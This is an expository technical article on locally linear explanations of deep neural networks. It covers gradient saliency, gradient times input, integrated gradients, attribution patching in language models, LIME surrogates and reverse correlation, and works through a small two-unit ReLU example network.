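# Locally linear explanations of deep neural networks

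## Networks as functions, and what it means to linearise one

A locally linear explanation of a deep neural network is a weighted sum of the input numbers, sometimes plus a constant, that stands in for the network at or around one particular input. The network itself is too complicated to read, since it may have millions or billions of parameters and hardly any of them means anything on its own. A weighted sum has one coefficient per input number, so a person can read the coefficients and form a view of which inputs drove the output. There are several ways to derive the weighted sum from the network, and they can give different results even when each is applied correctly.

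### What a network computes

A trained network is a fixed mathematical function that takes a list of $d$ numbers and returns one or more numbers. An image classifier takes a list of pixel values and returns a list of scores, one per category. A colour image of 100 by 100 pixels, with three values per pixel, is a list of 30,000 numbers. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), an early and influential paper on explaining such classifiers, used a network with 1,000 categories, trained on 1.2 million images.

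An explanation usually concerns one output at a time, so it is convenient to write the network as a function $f$ whose value is a single number. The choice of number matters. Simonyan and colleagues used the raw category scores rather than the probabilities that the network's last step computes from them, because the probability of "dog" can rise just because the score for "cat" falls.

Inside, the function is a chain of layers, and each layer consists of units. A unit takes the numbers that come out of the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, and adds one more constant, its bias:

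$$z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$$

Training consists of adjusting the weights and biases until the outputs are good. If weighted sums were all there was, stacking layers would be pointless, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. So each unit also passes $z$ through some nonlinear function. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

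A ReLU unit with a positive $z$ is "on" and passes its value along unchanged, and a unit with a negative $z$ is "off" and outputs zero. For example, ReLU(3) is 3 and ReLU(−2) is 0. The weights are fixed after training, but the set of units that are on differs from input to input, and all the nonlinearity of a ReLU network comes from this switching.

### Gradient, Jacobian and tangent

The partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ at an input $x$ is the change in the output divided by a small change in $x_i$, in the limit as that change shrinks to zero and with the other inputs held fixed. The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ is the list of all $d$ partial derivatives. A network with several outputs has one gradient per output, and the Jacobian is the matrix with these gradients as its rows. For a network with 30,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the Jacobian has 30 million entries.

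Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the derivative as a linear operator, represented by the Jacobian matrix, that turns a small change in the input into the corresponding change in the output. On this view, "linearising" a function at a point means replacing the function with that operator.

An explanation varies the input to a network while holding the weights fixed, whereas training adjusts the weights on fixed data. Backpropagation computes the gradients in both cases. A single backward pass gives the whole gradient of one output, so computing gradients takes very little compute.

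A network's Jacobian depends on the function the network computes, not on how the network implements it. Srinivas and Fleuret (2018), in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching*, point out that the Jacobian's size depends only on the number of inputs and outputs, so one can compare the Jacobians of two networks with quite different architectures. They also note that different weights can produce the same Jacobian. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, leaves the function and therefore its Jacobian unchanged.

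With the gradient in hand, one can write down the first-order Taylor approximation, or tangent. For a displacement $\Delta$ away from $x$,

$$f(x + \Delta) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x)\cdot\Delta = f(x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,\Delta_i$$

For example, the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2x_2$ has value 2 and gradient (4, 1) at the input (1, 2). For a step to (1.1, 2.1), the tangent approximation gives 2 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 2.5, and the true value is 2.541. For a step to (2, 3), it gives 7, and the true value is 12. For a smooth function, the error shrinks with the square of the step, so the approximation is accurate for small steps but may not be for large ones.

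In a ReLU network, by contrast, each ReLU has a slope of either 0 or 1 (undefined at $z = 0$), and a small enough step does not change it. The error for such a step is exactly zero, as Srinivas and Fleuret also observe. However, the gradient contains only the slopes at a point, so it does not show how far from that point they hold.

### Why the weights of a linear model look readable

The case for explaining a network by a linear map starts from models that are already linear, and Simonyan and colleagues introduce their method this way. If the score for a category were $w\cdot x + b$, with $x$ the image as a list of pixel values, they argue that the size of each weight would give the importance of its pixel. A deep network's score is a much more complicated function, but around one image the tangent approximates it by a function of the same form, with the gradient in place of $w$. The size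 of each gradient component is then read as the importance of its pixel.

Each weight in a linear function can be read on its own, because raising $x_i$ by one unit changes the output by $w_i$ whatever the values of $x_i$ and the other inputs. In a deep network, the slope for one pixel generally depends on the values of that pixel and all the others. Linearising the network at one input removes this dependence by treating the slopes at that input as constant.

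Even a truly linear model's coefficients need careful interpretation. They depend on the units of the inputs, so recording a length in metres instead of millimetres makes its coefficient a thousand times larger without changing the model's predictions. (Pixels share one scale, which is part of why this causes less trouble with images.) The coefficients also leave out the constant term, so $2x_1 + x_2$ and $2x_1 + x_2 + 50$ have identical weights but outputs that differ by 50. In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) point out that a linear model with $D$ inputs has $D + 1$ parameters, so a list of $D$ scores cannot fully summarise it. For functions made of several linear pieces, they prove that no such list can, in general, both depend only on which piece the input lies in and hold enough information to recover the output.

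### Sensitivity and contribution

The word "importance" in the argument above hides an ambiguity, and a linear model is the best place to see it because there is no approximation to blame. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use an example about money. A model forecasts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

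$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

The next dollar should go into the second investment, which returns $10 per dollar, against $1.05 for the first. Suppose the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The forecast is then $115,000, with $105,000 from the first investment and $10,000 from the second. (The paper misprints the last figure as $1,000, which is inconsistent with its own total.) It is correct to say that the second investment matters almost ten times as much, judged by return per dollar, and also that the first matters more than ten times as much, judged by its contribution to the forecast.

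A feature's sensitivity is how strongly a small change to the feature would affect the output, which in a linear model is $w_i$. Its contribution is how much of this particular output is due to the feature, which in a linear model is $w_ix_i$, measured from a baseline of zero. Someone who wants to know how to alter an outcome needs the sensitivity, while someone who asks why it happened usually wants the contribution.

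Sensitivities and contributions have different units. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), which deals with networks in geoscience, notes that a sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, and a contribution in units of output. In a model that predicts temperature from pressure, a sensitivity would be in degrees per hectopascal and a contribution in degrees. The paper also gives the function $\sin(X_1) + \cos(X_2)$ as an example. At $X_1 = \pi/2$ the sine is at its maximum, so its slope is zero and a tiny change to $X_1$ barely changes the output, even though the sine term contributes 1 to it.

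The gradient is a sensitivity, so reading it as a contribution is a mistake, and an easy one to make. *Towards Explaining Anomalies* (2018) puts the point concisely: sensitivity analysis explains the function's variation and not its value. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) shows what happens in practice. In a regression problem in which three features had linear effects, the plain gradient gave each of the three a relevance of about one throughout, as did SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. As slopes those numbers are sensible. As an account of how much each feature added to a given prediction they are useless, since they hardly move when the feature's value does. Researchers who apply networks in other fields now make the distinction explicitly: *Learning Topological Features of $\widehat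 Z$-invariants* (2026), a paper in mathematics, warns that a network can respond steeply to a feature that is not critical to its overall accuracy. (Importance for accuracy over a whole dataset is yet another quantity, and neither a slope nor a share of one output measures it.)

The usual fix is to multiply the gradient by the input, as *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) recommends for estimating the change in the output. This works perfectly in the investment example. But it requires a reference value, which the gradient does not, because $w_ix_i$ is the effect of moving the feature from zero to its present value. Zero is a natural starting point for an investment, but for a pixel it may mean black. A black pixel then contributes nothing by definition, even when the blackness identifies the object. With another reference value $x_i'$, the contribution becomes $w_i(x_i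 - x_i')$, and it can change size or sign.

Outside linear models, the reference can change the answer altogether. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. Relative to the reference (1, 0), only the second input has changed, so it gets all the credit. Relative to (0, 0), both inputs have changed, neither change alone would have altered the output, and two standard methods give each input half the credit. The network and its prediction are the same in both cases. It seems wrong to ask which result is the true contribution until the reference has been specified.

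An attribution is a score for each input feature that measures how much it mattered to one output. The literature uses the word for both sensitivities and contributions, but Sarpong and Commey prefer to keep it for contributions. They distinguish it from explanation, which also includes things like examples and rules, and from interpretability, which is a property of a model whose structure a person can follow. They also cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement is presumably due to differences in what the methods measure rather than to error.

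Papers on attribution use the labels "local" and "global" in opposite ways. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivities local and contributions global. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) does the reverse for linear models, calling the coefficients global and the input-scaled coefficients local. Both usages make sense, because a coefficient describes the effect of a small change but is also the same for every input. A reader therefore needs to check which meaning a paper uses.

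### Four local maps and a global alternative

"Linearising a network" can mean any of four constructions. The tangent is the linear function whose coefficients are the network's slopes at the input. A local surrogate is a weighted sum fitted to the network's outputs on many samples around the input. In a ReLU network, the exact linear piece is the weighted sum plus constant that the network equals throughout a region of inputs. The frozen-gate map, which has become important for language models, is the linear map that remains when the internal factors by which a network scales its own signals are held constant at their values for one input.

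All four describe the network at or near a single input. Engineers who study unknown nonlinear systems have an older alternative, the Volterra or Wiener series, which aims to cover all inputs with one formula. Both are polynomial series whose terms weight single inputs, then products of pairs, then products of triples, and so on.

### A small network to test them on

A toy network makes the differences between these objects easy to check by hand:

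$$g(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

It has two inputs and one hidden layer of two units. Both units add the inputs with weights of 1, one with a bias of 0 and the other with a bias of −1, and the output is the first unit minus the second. At the four corners of the unit square it takes these values:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | First unit | Second unit | $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
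| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If 1 means "true" and 0 means "false", $g$ computes a logical OR, which is true when at least one input is true. Unlike a logic gate, $g$ also accepts values between 0 and 1. For example, (0.3, 0.4) gives 0.7.

The input to explain is (1, 1), where $g = 1$. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) examines a two-input network of the same kind at the same point. The table shows why this point is awkward to explain: the output stays at 1 if either input is set to 0, but drops to 0 if both are. A sensible person might say that both inputs are responsible for the 1, or that either is, or might hesitate. Different linear maps also give different answers at this input, even though the function is fully known and fits on one line.

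## The derivative at the input

The simplest locally linear explanation of a network is its unmodified gradient at the input. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2010) proposed it for classifiers in general in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, before deep networks dominated the field. For a given data point, they took the derivative of a class probability with respect to every feature and called the list an explanation vector. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to deep image classifiers. For each colour pixel, they took the largest absolute value among its three derivatives and used it as the pixel's brightness in a picture called a saliency map. The method is usually called gradient saliency.

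Taking absolute values discards the sign, so a bright pixel may be one whose increase would raise the score or one whose increase would lower it. Gradient times input, which estimates a contribution rather than a sensitivity, keeps the sign:

$$A_i(x) = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) describes multiplying the gradient by the input as a simple special case of DeepLIFT, Shrikumar and colleagues' method of comparing each unit's activation with a reference value. The resulting scores add up to the output exactly in a ReLU network without biases, because doubling the input then doubles the output, but they generally don't in a network with biases.

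In the toy network $g$, the gradient at (0.3, 0.4) is (1, 1), so gradient saliency ranks the two inputs equally. Gradient times input gives them 0.3 and 0.4, which add up to the output of 0.7.

### How one backward pass computes the gradient

A small change to the input of one layer changes the layer's output by a matrix multiplication. The matrix is $J_\ell = D_\ell W_\ell$, where $W_\ell$ holds the layer's weights and $D_\ell$ is a diagonal matrix with the slopes of its nonlinear functions at the current input. The chain rule then gives the Jacobian of the whole network as a product, which Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, uses as the starting point for analysing networks with the tools of control engineering:

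$$J = (D_LW_L)(D_{L-1}W_{L-1})\cdots(D_1W_1)$$

The order in which a computer multiplies these matrices matters a great deal for the cost. For a single output, the leftmost factor is a single row. Multiplying from the left therefore only ever involves a row times a matrix, and the running result is always one row of numbers. This is the backward pass, and it costs roughly as much as running the network forwards. In $g$ at (0.3, 0.4), the first unit is on and the second is off, so the calculation is

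$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

A language model first replaces each input token (a word or piece of a word) with its embedding, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, so the gradient has as many components for each token. To get a single score per token, Liu and colleagues take the length of that token's part of the gradient. This length equals the largest change in the output, per unit of distance, that any small movement of the embedding could produce. Computing a full Jacobian for one token would take one backward pass per output dimension, but computing their score takes a single pass for all tokens.

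In one example, the language model LLaMA-3.2 1B assigns some probability to a person being "liberal" and some to "conservative". By this score, the first probability depends mainly on the word "Columbia" in the prompt and the second on "the South". The score is a length, so, like a saliency map, it doesn't show whether a word raises or lowers the probability. Also, most small changes to an embedding don't produce the embedding of another word, so the score measures sensitivity to changes that no actual text could make.

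### How far the tangent reaches

The tangent treats the slopes at $x$ as fixed, so its error comes from their changing along the way. Let $M$ be the fastest rate at which they change on the straight line from $x$ to $x + \Delta$. (Formally, $M$ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, whose off-diagonal entries describe interactions between inputs.) After a fraction $t$ of the step, the slope in the direction of travel differs from its starting value by at most $Mt\lVert\Delta\rVert$. Adding up these differences over the whole step gives the bound

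$$\left|f(x+\Delta) - f(x) - \nabla f(x)\cdot\Delta\right| \le \tfrac{1}{2}M\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

For the function $x_1^2x_2$ at (1, 2), the second derivatives predict that the tangent approximation will be off by 0.04 for the step to (1.1, 2.1) and by 4 for the step to (2, 3). The actual errors are 0.041 and 5, and the differences come from the third derivatives.

By this bound, the error stays below a tolerance $\varepsilon$ if the step is shorter than $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/M}$, so a hundred times more curvature shortens this distance by a factor of ten. The tangent predicts a change of at most $\lVert\nabla f\rVert\lVert\Delta\rVert$, and the bound on the error exceeds this once the step is longer than $2\lVert\nabla f\rVert/M$. A small gradient in a strongly curved region is therefore a poor predictor of how $f$ changes, except over very short steps.

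The bound is easy to misapply to ReLU networks, because their curvature is zero wherever it is defined and undefined where a unit switches. For example, the tangent of $g$ at (0.3, 0.4) is exact when the two inputs sum to between 0 and 1, but at (0.8, 0.9) it gives 1.7 when the true output is 1.

### Saturation

At (1, 1), both units of $g$ are on, so the middle matrix in the calculation above becomes the identity. The contributions of the two units cancel, and both the gradient and gradient times input are (0, 0). This is correct for small changes; for example, the output at (0.9, 0.95) is still 1. But the tangent at (1, 1) gives an output of 1 for every displacement, while setting both inputs to zero takes the actual output from 1 to 0. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the zeros that neither input mattered.

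This is saturation, and there is no reason to expect it only in toy examples. An image may contain several cues that are each enough to determine the category, so a small change to any one of them makes little difference. Many smooth nonlinear functions also saturate because they flatten out for large inputs. Moon compared several operating points of two very small networks with smooth units and found that saturation lowered the sensitivity of hidden units to the input. It also changed which units ranked as the most important, so it does more than shrink all the sensitivities by a common factor.

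Sometimes the gradient is zero by construction. Liu and colleagues wanted to score tokens by how much they change a language model's whole predicted distribution over next words, using the standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is zero when the distribution has not changed and positive otherwise, so it is at its minimum at the unperturbed input, and its gradient there is zero. A first-order explanation would therefore give every token a score of zero. Liu and colleagues instead use the second-order term, which they can compute from the Jacobian and the output probabilities without differentiating the network twice.

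### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, responded to saturation by collecting slopes on the way to the input instead of only at the input. Their method, integrated gradients, needs a baseline $x'$, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies by the distance each feature has travelled:

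$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

By the chain rule, the sum of these terms over all features is the integral of the output's rate of change along the line. The sum therefore equals $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

For $g$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the line consists of the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, whose inputs sum to $2\alpha$. In the first half of the line, only the first unit is on and the gradient is (1, 1). In the second half, both units are on and the gradient is (0, 0), so the gradient at the endpoint misses the change that occurs in the first half. The average gradient is (0.5, 0.5), so each input receives 0.5, and together they account for the whole change in $g$ from 0 to 1.

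Computation is the least of the method's drawbacks. A program approximates the integral by a sum over points on the line, and each point requires a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough in practice. Completeness provides a check on the approximation, since the scores should add up to the change in output.

The choice of baseline is harder. From the baseline (1, 0), the inputs on the way to (1, 1) never sum to less than 1, so the gradient is zero throughout and both inputs receive a score of 0. These scores correctly reflect that the output is the same at both points, but most people have a different question in mind. The straight line is also a choice. Raising $x_1$ from 0 to 1 first and $x_2$ afterwards would assign the scores 1 and 0, and the opposite order would reverse them. Liu and colleagues write that integrated gradients eliminate path-dependence,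 but it would be more accurate to say that the method uses one fixed path.

Most importantly, the result is no longer local. The scores at (1, 1) come entirely from inputs less than halfway along the path to that point. In an image classifier, such inputs are dimmed pictures unlike anything in the training data, and in a language model they are mixtures of embeddings that match no word. (Sanyal and Ren, whom Liu and colleagues cite, adapted the path to the discrete set of word embeddings.) The scores also don't predict the effect of changing one input. Setting either $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone to 0 at (1, 1) leaves the output unchanged, although each has a score of 0.5.

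### Why gradients of deep networks are noisy

Saliency maps of deep image classifiers often look like scattered dots with a faint outline of the object. The computation isn't at fault, because backpropagation gives the derivative to within rounding error. The function itself is rough on a small scale, as in this example with one input:

$$f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$$

The function $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ stays within 0.01 of the line $y = x$, but its derivative, $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, swings between −9 and 11. The derivative at one point is therefore almost useless as a description of the function, even though it is exact. The second derivative reaches 10,000, so the Taylor error bound guarantees that the linear approximation is accurate to 0.01 only for steps up to about 0.0014.

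Depth makes such roughness more likely. The gradient is a sum over all the paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes a product of weights and slopes, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. When one ReLU switches off, every path through it drops out of the sum. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* that in plain deep ReLU networks at initialisation, the correlation between gradients at nearby inputs decays exponentially with depth, until the gradients resemble white noise. Skip connections, which let a layer's input bypass the layer and rejoin its output, slow this decay considerably.

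SmoothGrad's averaging reduces the noise, but the averaged gradient describes the network's behaviour around an input rather than at it. The maps' better appearance is weak evidence that they explain the network better, since some attractive maps hardly change when researchers replace a network's trained weights with random ones.

### Attribution patching

The same first-order estimate works for any number inside a network, and language model researchers use it more often there than at the input. A language model has one vector per token position at each layer. The layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them, and the running total is called the residual stream. Attention moves information between positions by giving each position a weighted average of vectors from earlier positions.

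Researchers use activation patching to find out which of these internal activations matter. They run the model on two prompts, such as "The capital of Spain is" and "The capital of France is". They then repeat the first run with one activation copied from the second, and record how far the output moves from "Madrid" towards "Paris". This measures the effect of the change without approximation, but every activation needs its own run. GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, has 144 attention heads (the units that compute those averages), so testing each head at each position of a 20-token prompt takes 2,880 runs.

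Attribution patching replaces the runs with a tangent. Let $h$ be an activation in the first run, $h'$ its value in the second, and $y$ the output of interest. The estimate is

$$y(h') - y(h) \approx \nabla_h\,y\cdot(h' - h)$$

Two forward passes give all the values of $h$ and $h'$, and one backward pass gives all the gradients, so the number of passes no longer depends on the number of activations. Neel Nanda (2023) described the method in *Attribution Patching*. Formally, it is gradient times input with a reference value, applied to a hidden activation.

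The method also fails where the tangent fails. For a patch from (1, 1) to (0.1, 0.1) in $g$, the true effect is −0.8, but the estimate is zero because the gradient at (1, 1) is zero. For the reverse patch, the true effect is +0.8 and the estimate is +1.8. How often such errors occur in practice depends on how large a patch is compared with the region in which the model responds linearly.

### How far first-order predictions hold in language models

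Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026), in *Transformer Field Theory*, measured this linear region in GPT-2-type models. Their main prompt was a list of countries and capitals ending in "The capital of Spain is", and they measured the difference between the raw scores of "Madrid" and "London". In the first test, they added increasing amounts of a fixed direction to the residual stream at the last token after layer 7, and compared the response with a straight line fitted near zero. The deviation stayed mostly below 20% over the range they plotted. So did the difference between the effect of adding two directions together and the sum of their separate effects. They give amplitudes as multiples of a unit-length direction, so the size of the linear region can't be read as a percentage of the activation's length.

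They then compared the effects predicted by the actual gradient with measured effects at many layers and positions. When pooled, predictions and measurements lay along the diagonal, but individual sites varied more. Of the four sites they show in detail, one followed the tangent closely, one followed it only partly, one responded too weakly for its relative error to mean much, and one was strongly nonlinear. These four are illustrations, so we can't tell from them how common nonlinear sites are.

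The most encouraging result concerns patches between real prompts. For 20 pairs of countries, Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez computed the difference between the two prompts' activations at the last token after layer 10 of GPT-2 small, and added varying amounts of it to the first prompt's activations. The gradient predicted the effects with a small median relative error over the whole range. However, the model's twelve layers are numbered from zero, so only one remains after layer 10, and a linear prediction is more likely to succeed when so little nonlinear computation is left. Patches in early layers would need a separate test.

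Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, study individual layers of a larger and more recent model, mainly Llama 3.1 8B, to see how each responds to the contribution of the layer just before it. To check that the layer's Jacobian predicted this response well enough, they scaled the earlier contribution up or down by as much as half and divided the error of the linear prediction by the size of the true response. Over 46 randomly chosen cases, this relative error was consistently around 5% for changes of less than 10%. (The scalings they list go up in steps of a tenth, so the figure presumably describes changes of about 10%.) They tested only the direction of the earlier layer's contribution, which matters to the layer in question, and other directions may behave differently. The check also doesn't cover the errors that can build up over a whole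 network.

Their main finding is that, in five of the seven model families they studied, a layer tends to write the opposite of part of what the previous layer wrote. This appears in the Jacobians as eigenvalues near −1. If the earlier layer adds a little more in one of the corresponding directions, the next layer removes about the same amount, so the net first-order effect is close to zero. When the earlier contribution is scaled up moderately, the correction grows roughly in proportion, but it weakens once the contribution exceeds two or three times its normal size. A large intervention can therefore have an effect that the derivative at the original activation does not predict.

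Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, measured how similar the Jacobians of one layer are at different inputs. If the Jacobians barely differ, one can be used for many prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, they sampled 50 Jacobians per layer and compared them in pairs on a scale from 0 to 1. For unrelated prompts, the similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle. For prompts about a single concept, it was around 0.5 in the middle layers.

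These numbers are weaker evidence of linearity than the title suggests. A similarity of 0.5 isn't high, and the score compares Jacobians with each other rather than with what the model does when its activations change. The score also uses only the directions in which a layer's output moves most and their strengths. Two Jacobians could therefore score a perfect 1 while responding to entirely different input directions, and explanations are usually about the input directions.

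Skifstad and colleagues also estimate the constant in the quadratic error bound, one layer at a time, and find that the resulting bound holds in ten test runs. This was to be expected, since they set the constant to the largest value seen in sampled runs. More impressively, they use a fixed set of Jacobians to steer the model's activations, which cut the share of toxic continuations in Gemma-2-2B from 4.16% to 0.18%. But their controller can succeed with a fairly rough linear model because it measures the activation at each layer and corrects for any deviation, whereas an explanation has no such feedback.

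### Known errors of attribution patching and their corrections

In *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) studied when attribution patching misses components that real patching shows to be important. They traced many of these misses to two causes.

Saturation in attention is one source of error in the linear approximation. A model computes attention weights with the softmax function, which turns scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. With two tokens and a score difference of 6, the first token receives a weight of 0.998, and the slope of that weight with respect to the difference is only 0.0025. If a patch lowers the difference by 8, the tangent predicts that the weight will fall by 0.02, but it actually falls by 0.88. Kramár and colleagues correct this by recomputing the softmax exactly for the patched scores and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. This takes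 little compute because the softmax is a small and fully known part of the model.

The other cause is cancellation. An activation can influence the output along several paths, and if positive and negative effects nearly balance, small relative errors in each become a large relative error in the total. In one of Moon's toy networks, a hidden unit receives a sensitivity of 0.370 along one path and −0.214 along another, for a sum of 0.156. If the first is 10% too large in size and the second 10% too small, the sum comes to 0.214, which is 37% too high. *AtP\** addresses this by repeating the backward pass several times, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averaging the absolute values of the estimates. Cancellation that depends on one layer then no longer hides the activation's effect. The method requires an extra backward pass per layer, and the averaging discards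 the sign of the effect.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, borrow from integrated gradients to select the connections in a model that carry out a task. They average the gradient over several inputs interpolated between the two prompts. The subnetworks selected this way reproduced the full model's behaviour better than those selected with a single gradient. Choosing a baseline is not much of a problem here, unlike with images, because the second prompt serves as one. However, no real prompt would produce the intermediate points.

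*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) changes the backward pass by replacing the derivatives of some components with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older attribution method that distributes the output backwards through the layers by fixed rules. For one task and one type of component in GPT-2 Large, estimates from ordinary attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with the effects of real patches, while the modified estimates had a correlation of 0.956. Both methods require two forward passes and one backward pass. The plain gradient was no better than guessing in that setting, despite the good agreement in late layers of GPT-2 small, so its accuracy probably varies widely with the site and the task. It is therefore safer to use attribution patching to draw up a shortlist, as Kramár and colleagues recommend, and then test the shortlisted components with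 real patches.

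## A line fitted to a neighbourhood

A local surrogate summarises a network's outputs at many nearby points, much as a straight line summarises a scatter plot. It can pick up changes that a derivative misses, because a derivative describes the network at a single point. Fitting the surrogate requires only the network's outputs, not its weights, but someone has to decide which inputs count as nearby.

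### LIME step by step

The best-known local surrogate is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). It works as follows:

1. Choose features that a person can understand. In a text these are words, and in an image they are "superpixels", which are connected patches of similar pixels. A list $z'$ of ones and zeros records which features are present.
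2. Make masked copies of the input by deleting random words or greying out random patches.
3. Run the network on each copy $z$ and record the output $f(z)$, for example the probability of one class.
4. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance $D$ from the original, $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$. The number $\sigma$, usually called the kernel width, sets how quickly the weights fall.
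5. Select $K$ features with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, and fit their coefficients by weighted least squares.

The procedure as a whole approximately solves the problem

$$\min_w \sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - w\cdot z'\big)^2 \quad\text{with at most } K \text{ nonzero coefficients.}$$

The first step makes the explanation readable, since a person can take in ten highlighted patches but not 30,000 pixel coefficients. It also makes a coefficient closer to a contribution than to a sensitivity, because a patch's coefficient estimates the effect of greying the patch out completely, with grey as the reference value. Some behaviour can't be explained by listing which patches are present or absent. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned images as "retro". They also concede that a network may be so nonlinear near an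 input that no faithful linear fit exists.

### The original experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues first checked whether LIME finds the features that a model uses. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews so that no prediction depended on more than ten words. LIME recovered over 90% of those words on average. A simpler procedure, which deletes one word at a time, did much worse on the trees, because deleting a single word often left the output unchanged. (The toy network $g$ has the same property at (1, 1).) This test favoured LIME, since the models used few features and logistic regression is already close to linear.

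Another experiment used a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism". It was right on 94% of held-out posts, but the explanations showed that it relied on words like "Posting", which have nothing to do with religion. On web pages about religion its accuracy was only 57.3%. A second version, trained without many of these words, scored lower on the posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). Crowd workers with no training in machine learning could usually tell from explanations which version would do better in the real world, although they also did well with explanations from the one-word-at-a-time procedure.

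The most famous experiment used a deliberately bad classifier of wolves and huskies. In its 20 training photos, every wolf was in snow and no husky was. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the same students also saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The experiment had no comparison group, so some of the change may come from answering the same questions twice. The test also suited LIME, because the flaw was a visible patch of background, which LIME can highlight.

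### Reverse correlation

Neuroscientists fitted lines to the responses of black boxes long before LIME. *Maximally Informative “Stimulus Energies” in the Analysis of Neural Responses* traces the approach to work by de Boer and coworkers on hearing. They wanted to separate the filtering of sound in the inner ear from the nonlinear process that turns the filtered sound into spikes, a neuron's brief electrical pulses.

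In their method, reverse correlation, the experimenter presents random noise, records when the neuron fires, and averages the pieces of stimulus that preceded the spikes. Parts of the stimulus that don't affect the neuron average out, leaving the parts that make it fire. For a neuron that applies one linear filter and then a fixed nonlinearity, this spike-triggered average is proportional to the filter under fairly mild conditions.

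If the response is a firing rate $r_i$ instead of a spike, each stimulus $s_i$ counts in proportion to the response:

$$\text{average} = \frac{\sum_i r_i\,s_i}{\sum_i r_i}$$

*Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation* applies this formula to a simulated network of the visual cortex, using 100,000 noise images. The formula works just as well on $g$. For noise with a standard deviation of 1 centred on (1, 1), the weighted average is about (1.19, 1.19), which is shifted from the centre in the direction that raises the output.

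This average is closely related to linear regression. If the rows of a matrix $S$ are the stimuli, measured from their mean, and $r$ lists the responses, the least-squares weights are $(S^{T}S)^{-1}S^{T}r$. *Models of Neuronal Stimulus-Response Functions* notes that this formula has a long history in neuroscience. The factor $S^{T}r$ is the response-weighted sum of the stimuli, and the other factor only rescales it when the stimulus values are uncorrelated and equally variable. Pixels in natural images are strongly correlated, so the plain average and the regression differ for these images. Correcting for the correlations may not be enough to recover the filter of a nonlinear neuron. *Estimating Receptive Fields from Responses to Natural Stimuli with Asymmetric Intensity Distributions* points out that this also requires spherical symmetry, meaning that all stimuli of the same overall strength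 are equally likely.

The essay *Reverse correlation* explicitly connects the method with LIME and argues that the size, shape and centre of the neighbourhood are all arbitrary. For example, a line fitted to a unit that squares its input has a slope of 0 if the noise is centred on 0 and a slope of 2 if it is centred on 1. In 1978, the physiologist Movshon and colleagues used this dependence on the centre to obtain a linear description of neurons in the visual cortex that respond roughly quadratically. They kept one line on the screen and measured the effect of adding a second.

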